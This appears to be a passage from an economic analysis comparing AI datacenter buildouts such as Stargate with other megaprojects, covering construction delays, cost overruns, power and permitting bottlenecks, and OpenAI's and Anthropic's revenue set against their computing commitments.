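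The 2026 costing standard divides every fusion plant into the same list of cost accounts, with one slot for the most distinctive equipment: magnets in a design like SPARC, lasers in one like NIF and pulsed-power systems in one like Helion's. This lets planners compare very different machines line by line. The new version replaces single figures with ranges for material prices, the maturity of each technology and how quickly costs fall with repetition. Combining these ranges gives a distribution of possible costs for the whole plant.

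The two methods work best together. A cost model built from parts can show a planner that magnets matter more than buildings, but it includes only the risks someone thought to include. The estimates for the canceled stellarator missed the rework even though outsiders had checked them. A reference class already includes such surprises.

A mixed class is much less reliable for choosing the exact size of the correction, which depends on how the project types are weighted. For a plant with an engineering estimate of $5 billion, the average overrun in Flyvbjerg's data for rail (39 percent) gives a corrected budget of about $7 billion, and the average for nuclear power (120 percent) gives $11 billion. Adding aerospace (60 percent) and weighting all three equally gives about $8.7 billion, while giving nuclear power half the weight and splitting the rest equally gives $9.2 billion. No statistical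 test can pick the right weights until there are fusion plants to compare, so a planner who wants a lower budget can get one by arguing that fusion is more like rail.

Better records would help, because public data often include only the estimate at the final investment decision and the final cost, while earlier estimates and lists of known risks stay confidential. ITER, the most relevant project in the class, has no final cost yet and no agreed total.

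Even perfect records of cost overruns would omit the most important risk for a new technology, which is that it won't work. Railways and fission plants may open late and over budget, but engineers know the technology works. A fusion plant could be built on budget and never generate net electricity. Planners have to estimate the likelihood of that separately, from physics and prototype results.

AI campuses carry less of this risk, because the chips, substations and cooling systems they need are already in use elsewhere. A planner could reasonably build a mixed class for them from buildings, power lines and large computer installations. That class would be a better basis for estimating construction cost and delay than STEP's class is for fusion, but it couldn't be used to estimate whether the models trained there will be worth their cost.

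## Stargate and other AI campuses: schedules and costs so far

Stargate, OpenAI's AI campus program, is an early test of whether such campuses run late and over budget as other megaprojects do. OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced it in January 2025 as a $500 billion joint venture to build 10 gigawatts of datacenters. The name now covers all of OpenAI's datacenter plans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The first campus went up quickly, but most of the program is still under construction or exists only as signed contracts.

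### Contracted and running capacity

The original goal was to "secure" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) puts the total above that already. But that total consists of signed contracts, as Bloomberg points out, and much of the capacity hasn't been built yet.

The table compares OpenAI's totals with the computing power running at Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas. The totals for 2025 come from OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* and, for September, OpenAI (2025). The figures for running power come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a directory that the research group compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. They count IT power, which is the power available to the computers, and exclude cooling and other overheads.

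| Date | Total announced by OpenAI | IT power running at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Goal of 10 GW by 2029 | None |
| July 2025 | More than 5 GW under development | First racks arriving |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW planned | 0.10 GW |
| April 2026 | More than 10 GW contracted | 0.21 GW |
| August 2026 | The same, plus about 8 GW in Ohio | 0.41 GW |
| November 2026 | At least as much as in August | 0.82 GW |

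By November, Abilene had reached about 8 percent of the 10-gigawatt goal, or 12 percent with cooling included. OpenAI also has computing capacity through contracts with Amazon and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Most of the other Stargate campuses aren't due until 2028, so the low percentage doesn't show that the program is late. Workers began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, eight months before the Stargate announcement, so Abilene's schedule is weak evidence of how quickly the program can start and finish a new site.

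In September 2025, OpenAI expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of that year. In April it announced that it had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, so the total at the end of January was probably nearer 7. OpenAI finished signing the contracts a few months later than it had expected, but still years ahead of the original goal.

The figures for how much of Abilene is operating are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a review published on April 17, estimated that four of the site's eight buildings were operating. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts was running, which is two buildings, and Epoch AI has since moved its opening date for the next two to late May. Satellite images can show whether a building looks finished, but not whether the chips inside are working. Oracle's last confirmed figure was 618 megawatts, on September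 10. For the final two buildings, Epoch AI inferred an opening date of around November 1 from the pace of an earlier building.

### Sites delayed, dropped and added

The other six American sites in Epoch AI's April review are at much earlier stages. Their capacities in the table include cooling, and the completion dates are Epoch AI's projections.

| Site | Planned capacity | Work began | Projected completion | Latest state |
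|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | Under construction in September 2026, power supply in doubt |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Mid-2025 | Late 2028 | Construction well underway in October 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2025 | Late 2028 | Financing secured in April 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Late 2028 | Foundation work in February 2026 |
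| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mid-2025 | Late 2028 | No power online in July 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Late 2025 | Unknown | Some land cleared by February 2026 |

Milam and Lordstown are the furthest behind what OpenAI first described. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the two sites could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, and that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. Five months later, satellite images of Lordstown showed no large-scale datacenter construction, and the town has since banned future datacenters. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* still listed no power online in July 2026. If Milam is complete at the end of 2028, it will have taken about 39 months from the announcement instead of 18. An investor who relied on OpenAI's statement would have expected revenue much sooner, although "could reach" is not a firm commitment.

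MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) lists halted Stargate plans in the United Kingdom and Norway and a decision not to expand the Abilene campus. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead* reports that OpenAI paused the British project because of high energy costs and dropped the Norwegian one entirely. The Abilene expansion would have raised the campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft has since taken the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so a datacenter may still be built there.

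In August 2026 OpenAI more than replaced this lost capacity by announcing a 20-year lease on about 8 gigawatts of IT power at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and own the campus, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available, which leaves much of the cost of a delay with SB Energy and its backers. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

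*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for the campus. That is about $3.7 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice the $2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh allows for power infrastructure in his typical campus.

### How often datacenters run late

Most published figures on datacenter delays come from companies that sell data or software to the industry, so their warnings are also advertising, and the companies count different things.

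SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images, estimates that about 40 percent of American AI data center projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and finished foundations, then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews.

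In one of its examples, the estimated delay depends on which promised date is used. According to Tom's Hardware, the whole Shackelford County campus was due in the second half of 2026, but only one of its ten buildings showed signs of development in April. Epoch AI found that the developer, Vantage, had promised only to hand over the first building by late 2026, not to have it operating by then. SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic for that building. The likely delay was therefore months for one building rather than years for the whole campus.

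Oracle, OpenAI and SB Energy denied that their Texas projects were late. But MEED reports that in December 2025 Oracle had already moved several of OpenAI's datacenters from 2027 to 2028. A company can truthfully say that a project is on schedule if it measures from the revised date.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a warning from Sightline Climate, another data company, that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of that year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction, while 5 gigawatts was being built. A datacenter typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the 11 gigawatts could open on time only if builders worked much faster than usual. The 2026 warning is a forecast based on sites with no visible construction, but Sightline also found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were delayed.

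Foresight, which sells project management software, has a far worse figure. Its co-founder Atif Ansar, who teaches at Oxford, told Fierce Network in *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine in ten datacenters are late, by 34 percent on average. With that average delay, a two-year project would take about 32 months. Foresight built its models partly on confidential records from private equity companies that finance datacenters.

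Sightline's figure of a quarter and Foresight's nine in ten can both be right if they define delay differently. Foresight apparently counts any delay against a project's own schedule, so a datacenter due in March that opens in May is late. If Sightline counts only projects that miss their planned year, the same datacenter is on time. Foresight's 34 percent schedule overrun is also below the 45 percent average for dams, so datacenters don't look exceptionally slow even on this pessimistic estimate.

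### Announced but not started

Many of the datacenters in headlines about delay have not started construction. GlobalData, a commercial research company whose analysts wrote the MEED article, counted 583 projects announced in 2025. By June 2026, 526 of them, or 90 percent, had not reached construction. GlobalData rated the chance of reaching it as high for 31 of these, medium for 387 and low for 108.

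An AI datacenter takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build, so a project announced in late 2025 could easily be on schedule without any construction by June. The 90 percent is therefore not a failure rate. The 149 projects announced in 2023 that still hadn't started are a worse sign, but calculating a percentage would require the total announced that year.

Flyvbjerg measures cost overruns from the final investment decision, so his figures exclude projects dropped before then. A developer that drops a plan that early usually loses some land, deposits and planning work, whereas a half-built campus can tie up billions of dollars. Cancellations before construction are therefore weak evidence that the campuses that get built will lose money, and they may help those campuses by reducing competition.

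Counts of troubled projects often mix these outcomes. According to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026), the Financial Times published one firm's count in October 2026 of at least 47 large American projects that were delayed, were withdrawn or failed to win approval that year. The count covers only large projects and doesn't separate those that started from those that didn't, so it can't be used to check SynMax's 40 percent figure.

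### Build times and a check on the forecasts

The biggest AI campuses are built very quickly by megaproject standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At Abilene, the first building took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and all eight buildings took about 29 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, including cooling.

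This speed is an advantage over dams and reactors. Abilene's eight buildings of 103 megawatts each are also the kind of repeated unit that Flyvbjerg recommends. The campus could earn money early because its first building was in use more than a year before its last.

Epoch AI measures build time from the first visible land clearing or construction, which leaves out much of the time spent securing land, permits and power. It counts a site as operational at the first sign that it is drawing power, even if the campus is incomplete. The sample includes only campuses that got far enough to be worth tracking. A project built quickly can still be late if the developer promised to finish it sooner.

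In 2025, Epoch AI named five campuses that would probably reach one gigawatt of total power in 2026. As a rough check, the table compares those forecast dates with Epoch AI's later figures. Multiplying IT power by 1.3, Epoch AI's usual ratio, gives approximate total power.

| Campus | Forecast month for 1 GW | IT power by November 2026 | Approximate total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January | 1,037 MW | 1.3 GW |
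| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February | 1,246 MW | 1.6 GW |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March, borderline | Below 676 MW | Below 0.9 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 676 MW | 0.9 GW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July | 824 MW | 1.1 GW |

Abilene probably passed one gigawatt around the start of November, three or four months after the forecast date. Prometheus and Fayetteville still seem to have been below that level, so three of the five campuses missed their forecast by about three months or more. That is roughly in line with the warnings from SynMax and Sightline. But five campuses are a small sample, and Epoch AI estimated the dates from outside, so some of the misses may reflect its errors rather than the builders' delays. The ratio is also uncertain, and at Abilene it is closer to 1.5. The year's full results will be a better test.

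### The price of Saline Township

The developer Related Digital estimated the cost of its campus in Saline Township, Michigan, at $7 billion when it announced the project in 2025. The price was $16 billion by the time it secured financing in April 2026, according to Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*. That 129 percent increase is larger than the average cost overrun for nuclear plants. The developer didn't answer questions about the increase.

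Construction inflation explains only a small part of the increase. In a survey by the consultants Turner & Townsend, almost half of respondents reported that bids had risen by 6 to 15 percent in a year, and another 21 percent reported larger increases. A 15 percent rise would have taken $7 billion to about $8 billion, leaving another $8 billion unexplained.

Judging by the cost per megawatt, $16 billion looks like a normal price for the whole campus without its chips, which Oracle will own. Spread over the planned 1.4 gigawatts, it is about $11.4 million per megawatt, almost exactly the $11.3 million that the property company JLL forecasts as the worldwide average construction cost for 2026. It is also a little below the roughly $18 billion implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for buildings and power. The original $7 billion is only $5 million per megawatt, about half the usual cost of even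 a standard datacenter.

The first estimate may have covered only part of the campus, or left out costs that a financing package normally includes, such as interest during construction. It may also have been much too low, either from optimism or because a smaller number was easier to present. Public figures don't show how much of the $9 billion difference each of these explains. Waste on the building site can account for very little of it, since satellite images from March 2026 showed only foundation work for the first building. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reported the groundbreaking in June.

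This increase is a cost overrun only to the extent that it exceeds what Related Digital expected to pay when it decided to build. Work began in late 2025, before the financing was complete. If the developer still expected to pay $7 billion then, the whole increase is an overrun. If it had already settled on a larger project or a fuller estimate, most of the increase is a change in scope or accounting, and any construction overrun is still to come. The cost per megawatt makes the second explanation more likely.

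Figures for the whole industry have a similar problem. Tolomia reports that the average American datacenter cost $960 per square foot in the year to November 2025, up 80 percent from $534 a year earlier. Yet Turner & Townsend found that the cost per watt of a traditional air-cooled datacenter had risen only 5.5 percent. Much of the 80 percent increase probably comes from a shift to AI datacenters, which fit far more power and cooling into each square foot. Epoch AI puts Abilene's cost at $31.2 billion including chips, but it assigns the same $3.9 billion to every building, so the estimate can't reveal an overrun.

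### What holds construction up

Ansar argues that the main cause of delay is poor estimation, not power or equipment, because developers already know how long those take. This is persuasive for transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming electricity. Tolomia cites a 2025 survey by the energy consultants Wood Mackenzie in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive. A developer who orders one when construction starts and promises to open in 16 months should expect to miss the date. Wood Mackenzie also found that supply fell 30 percent short of demand and that unit costs had risen 77 percent since 2019.

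Abilene avoided this wait at first because it already had a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, that could power two buildings. The much larger substation for the rest of the campus was nearly finished but not complete in January 2026. The Ohio campus will also start on mostly existing grid equipment, then need new power plants and transmission lines. How fast a campus opens its first buildings is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will finish.

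Grid connections can take two to six years, according to the property company CBRE. *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, August 2026) reported a delay involving the utility at a planned campus that would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta. At least three of the seven Stargate sites have turned to on-site gas generation to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Gas generation also involves waits, because some turbines ordered in 2025 won't arrive until 2028 to 2030, and the generators need permits and a gas supply.

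In July the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that trouble supplying gas to its fuel cells could delay the New Mexico campus, known as Project Jupiter, by a year or two, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). In September Oracle sent the site's developer a force majeure notice over power delays. A company uses such a notice to claim relief from a contract because of events beyond its control. Oracle was responsible for securing the power, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026).

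The notice doesn't prove that the campus will be late. Oracle says the project is still on schedule, and it had a reason to send the notice as a precaution, because doing so would let it pay a lower rent for longer if the campus opens late. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated a week before the notice, still projected capacity for the end of 2028.

Builders also lack workers. Tolomia reports that the American construction industry was short of about 439,000 people in November 2025, and that datacenter jobs pay up to 30 percent more than typical construction jobs. The largest crews at DataBank, a datacenter company, used to number about 750, but it expected to need 4,000 to 5,000 people at one campus. Higher pay can move electricians from one project to another, but training new ones takes years. If every campus plans to hire the same people, some will be late even though each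 schedule looks reasonable by itself.

Permits usually take six to 18 months, and a government can lengthen the wait without warning. Texas paused permits for datacenter gas plants for two months in the fall of 2026. When approvals resumed in November, the Shackelford County campus received a permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 megawatts, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter. Its earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the campus needed.

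Local opposition is even harder to account for in a schedule. Residents object to noise, land use, water demand and the effect on power bills. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* puts the value of projects canceled or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 at $130 billion. For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that cancellations then doubled, with $64 billion of planned investment halted in the third quarter. The three totals cover different categories, so their decline doesn't show that opposition is weakening. They are also planned budgets, mostly unspent.

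After the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would go ahead with its American expansion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). The company no longer uses nondisclosure agreements when it discusses new sites with public officials. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during the campaign that she would pause all datacenter permits until the state had new rules. Shackelford County already has its larger gas permit, but later projects in the state may have to wait.

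## OpenAI and Anthropic: revenue set against the cost of computing

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has so far grown faster than most forecasters expected, unlike demand for most megaprojects. But both companies rent most of their computing power and have promised to pay for far more of it than their current sales could cover.

### Has demand missed its forecasts?

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue (the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even AI 2027, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the leading company earning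 only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026, now looks too high.

The July count may also be somewhat high. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on documents that OpenAI showed investors in October. The documents put its annualized revenue at just under $50 billion at the end of September, about $20 billion below earlier press figures, apparently because the methods differed. Quarterly revenue is a safer test of the superforecasters' prediction. From July to September, OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic $17 billion, an annual rate of $108 billion, so revenue had passed the figure predicted for December by September at the latest.

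Anthropic also reports revenue gross, counting everything a customer pays even when a partner keeps a share. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that this inflates its figures compared with companies that count only their own share. But the combined total would fall below $90 billion only if excluding partners' shares removed more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

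Any demand shortfall depends on the datacenter builders' own forecasts, which are much higher than the superforecasters'. OpenAI has told investors that its revenue will triple from about $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Most of the Stargate campuses won't be finished until 2028, so the main test of the builders' demand forecasts is still to come.

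### Revenue, losses and commitments

The table compares the two companies' third quarters. OpenAI's commitments come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), and the rest of its column comes from Dina. Anthropic's figures come from the filings for its stock market listing in November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
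| Operating loss | About $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $1.03 |
| Spending commitments | $750 billion through 2030 | $895 billion |

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In dollars, the increase fell from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. An operating profit of $974 million also turned into a loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to about $5 billion of computing power rented on short notice. A $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

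Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026.

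Most of Anthropic's computing bill is for developing new models. In the first half of the year, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Serving customers is therefore very profitable at current prices. Revenue per dollar of total computing cost rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If sales slowed, Anthropic could cut its research computing, at the risk of falling behind its rivals, but its contracts limit how much money that would save.

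OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). But it spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts cited in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent above forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That implies OpenAI had planned for about $25 billion. Spending accelerated in the second half of the year, so this miss looks more like a cost overrun than a demand shortfall.

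OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 even if revenue reaches $105 billion, so it must be planning to spend roughly $145 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and OpenAI kept to that plan, it would burn $75 billion. It has already given investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round that it had scaled back.

Anthropic can pay its bills for longer than OpenAI can. About $70 billion of its computing commitments fall due within 12 months, roughly equal to its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised more than $100 billion in its stock market listing. It could therefore pay the next year's computing bills even if growth stopped. Paying the remaining $825 billion or so will depend on later revenue or more fundraising.

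Anthropic's customers have made few promises in return. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Contracts signed by June guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. By contrast, Tully found that 70 percent of its $630 billion in supply contracts, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Anthropic has promised its suppliers 13 times its annual sales, whereas a supermarket, which also has no contracts with its shoppers, makes no commitment on that scale.

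Ordering too little computing power is also expensive. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, point out that a developer without enough of it has to raise prices or offer a slower, less reliable service, and either could drive customers to a rival. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that after two years of roughly 1,000 percent growth nobody can usefully forecast the third. Anthropic's short-term rentals in the third quarter show what underestimating demand can cost. This helps explain large orders, but the cost of ordering too much could be many times higher and last for years.

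These orders also affect how investors should interpret cloud companies' backlogs, the value of contracts for services they have yet to deliver. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI together have $389.9 billion of such contracts with Anthropic alone. These contracts are good evidence that Anthropic expects demand, but its ability to pay depends on customers who have promised very little. The cloud companies then take on obligations of their own. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

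### What a gigawatt campus has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh's typical gigawatt campus costs $41 billion: $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power. To find the revenue it needs, an owner can convert each part into a level annual payment, as a bank does for a mortgage:

annual payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and investors require, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. At a 10 percent cost of capital, equipment that lasts five years costs $7.4 billion a year, and buildings that last 20 years cost $1.5 billion. Electricity adds about $0.5 billion, or $57 per megawatt-hour for a site running at full power all year. The total is $9.4 billion a year before staff and other costs. Maintenance, networking and other running costs would add $0.5 billion at the rates Carpinelli and colleagues estimate.

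The campus would hold about 5,850 racks. The table shows the revenue the campus needs for different chip lifespans, and the rent each occupied rack has to bring in.

| Useful life of equipment | Revenue needed per year | Rent per rack per year, all racks in use | Rent per rack per year, half in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13.3 billion | $2.3 million | $4.5 million |
| 5 years | $9.4 billion | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
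| 7 years | $7.8 billion | $1.3 million | $2.7 million |

An owner with a half-empty campus can't double the rent, because competitors with empty racks will be trying to fill them. If the rent stays at $1.6 million, the campus takes in $4.7 billion a year at half utilization. After electricity, that leaves at most about $22 billion over five years, less than the $28 billion spent on equipment.

The calculation favors the owner in some ways, because it assumes that the campus starts earning as soon as the money is spent and that rents stay level while newer chips come onto the market. If the income that pays for the equipment instead fell by 25 percent a year over five years, the equipment would have to earn $11.5 billion in its first year rather than $7.4 billion. The campus would then need about $13.5 billion in total that year, slightly more than if its chips lasted only three years at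 level rents.

### Why published estimates disagree

Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that an AI datacenter can pay for itself in "around 1 year", with a wide margin for error. They put the cost of a rack with 72 GPUs at $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building, power and cooling. At cloud companies' list prices in October 2025, such a rack would bring in between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year and cost about $0.19 million a year to run. At the lowest of these prices, it would pay for itself in about eight months, which is faster than their estimate.

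Construction cost explains little of the gap between this estimate and the five-year break-even. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs about $7 million per rack, and even at that cost, payback would take only 13 months. The gap comes mainly from the price of computing. Carpinelli and colleagues use on-demand prices, which customers pay by the hour without a long-term commitment, and assume that every rack is always in use. At the lowest of these prices, a gigawatt campus would bring in about $39 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI's annualized revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI has several such campuses on order, so it can't be planning to pay close to that much for each.

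Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much capacity is rented on long contracts or at what discount, so their estimate is best read as a measure of how far rents can fall. With five-year chips and every rack in use, the lowest on-demand price could drop by about three-quarters before the campus earned less than 10 percent, ignoring staff and other costs. At half utilization, it could drop by about half. Both margins are large, but bandwidth prices fell further than that in two years during the fiber glut.

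Recent evidence on chip rents is mixed. According to Anthropic's filing, short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, which suggests that chips were scarce in the summer of 2026. Customers who can leave at short notice normally pay some premium, but Anthropic is unlikely to have spent $5 billion on short-term computing if it had enough capacity elsewhere. Around the start of December, however, The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. A few months of lower rents would make October 2025 list prices a poor basis for a forecast, though they wouldn't prove a glut.

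JP Morgan estimated in late 2025 that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10 percent return. That is six times the annual rate at which OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At $9.4 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, $650 billion would support about 69 gigawatts. The 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the United States by the end of 2032 would need about $1.7 trillion a year, so JP Morgan's estimate is not especially pessimistic.

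These totals include more than the two developers' sales. Google and Meta use AI in their own search and advertising businesses, and cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other customers. Adding up revenue across the industry also risks counting the same dollar twice, since a developer pays its cloud bill with money from its own customers.

Wachter and Wachter use companies' capital spending to infer how much growth those companies must expect. The five largest hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter expect that to reach $755 billion in 2026, based mostly on the companies' guidance, and $1,090 billion in 2027, by their own estimate. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just earns its required return. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to how productive that equipment is, so they can infer the size of the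 productivity increase a company expects from the size of its surge in investment.

As a simplified example, suppose a company owns 100 units of equipment and replaces 28 of them each year. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, it will want 270 units. It then has to buy 170 more on top of the usual 28, so its spending rises about sevenfold for a year. The projected increase from $155 billion to $1,090 billion is also about sevenfold, and in Wachter and Wachter's fuller model it likewise corresponds to a productivity increase of about 2.7 times.

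They then allow for further jumps of the same size, each with a 50 percent chance per year over two years. Depending on how many occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030 and makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy. Even the lowest figure, which assumes no further jumps, is far above most estimates based on the tasks that AI can do.

This method is weak because it assumes the investors are right. Applied to the fiber carriers in 1999, it would have implied an enormous rise in demand, because the carriers were spending as if one were coming. It also does not account for investment that companies make mainly to keep up with rivals. The 2.7 is therefore a good measure of how much success the spending needs in order to pay off, but only weak evidence that it will pay off.

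### Efficiency gains and the life of a chip

Better software and chips reduce the computing needed for each task. If they improve quickly enough, developers could do all their work in 2028 with part of the capacity they have ordered. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* cites OpenAI employee Dane Vahey's claim that the price of using AI models fell 99 percent in 18 months.

The usual reply is that cheaper use raises total use, which economists call a rebound effect. Whether this protects the datacenters depends on its size. If the computing needed per task falls by half, customers must run more than twice as many tasks for total demand for computing to rise. If it falls by 99 percent, they must run more than 100 times as many.

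Anthropic's accounts suggest that growth in use has more than offset price cuts so far. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so other growth, mostly from heavier use, added about $6 billion. This is encouraging for the builders, but it doesn't show how much of the growth came from lower prices, because Anthropic's models also improved and attracted work that earlier ones couldn't do. A rebound may also be brief, as it was on the Swiss academic network's link.

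Even a strong rebound might not help the owner of old chips. Suppose a new rack costs as much to own and run as an old one but does three times the work. Once new racks are plentiful, a customer has no reason to pay more than a third of the new rack's rent for the old one, however much total demand has grown. During a shortage, though, customers rent whatever they can get, so owners of old chips keep earning money. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on how many new chips other companies install.

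Carpinelli and colleagues think that fears about short chip lives may be overstated. Owners can move older chips to less demanding tasks, and slower progress in chip manufacturing may lengthen the time between replacements, although heat may wear chips out sooner. Their main reassurance is that a chip can pay for itself before it becomes obsolete, but this depends on the on-demand prices in their payback estimate. They worry more about cash, because an owner who has to replace two-thirds of a campus every few years must spend much of the campus's income on new equipment. Investors may therefore receive little even if the campus has plenty of customers.

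Anthropic is taking on more of this risk. It has mostly rented complete datacenter capacity, leaving its suppliers to buy the chips, but Tully reports that it will now sometimes buy chips and install them in datacenters that others operate. This could be cheaper than renting if the chips last, but Anthropic will bear the loss if they become obsolete early.

### A few customers, partly funded by their suppliers

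Much of the new capacity is meant for the same two customers. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon's capital spending will be $285 billion in 2027, based partly on commitments by Anthropic to use 5 gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips and by OpenAI to use 2 gigawatts. If they had the same break-even point as a typical campus, those 7 gigawatts would have to bring in about $66 billion a year, although Amazon's chips may cost less than Nvidia's. That is more than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined revenue, and it would cover only the computing they buy from Amazon, one of their suppliers.

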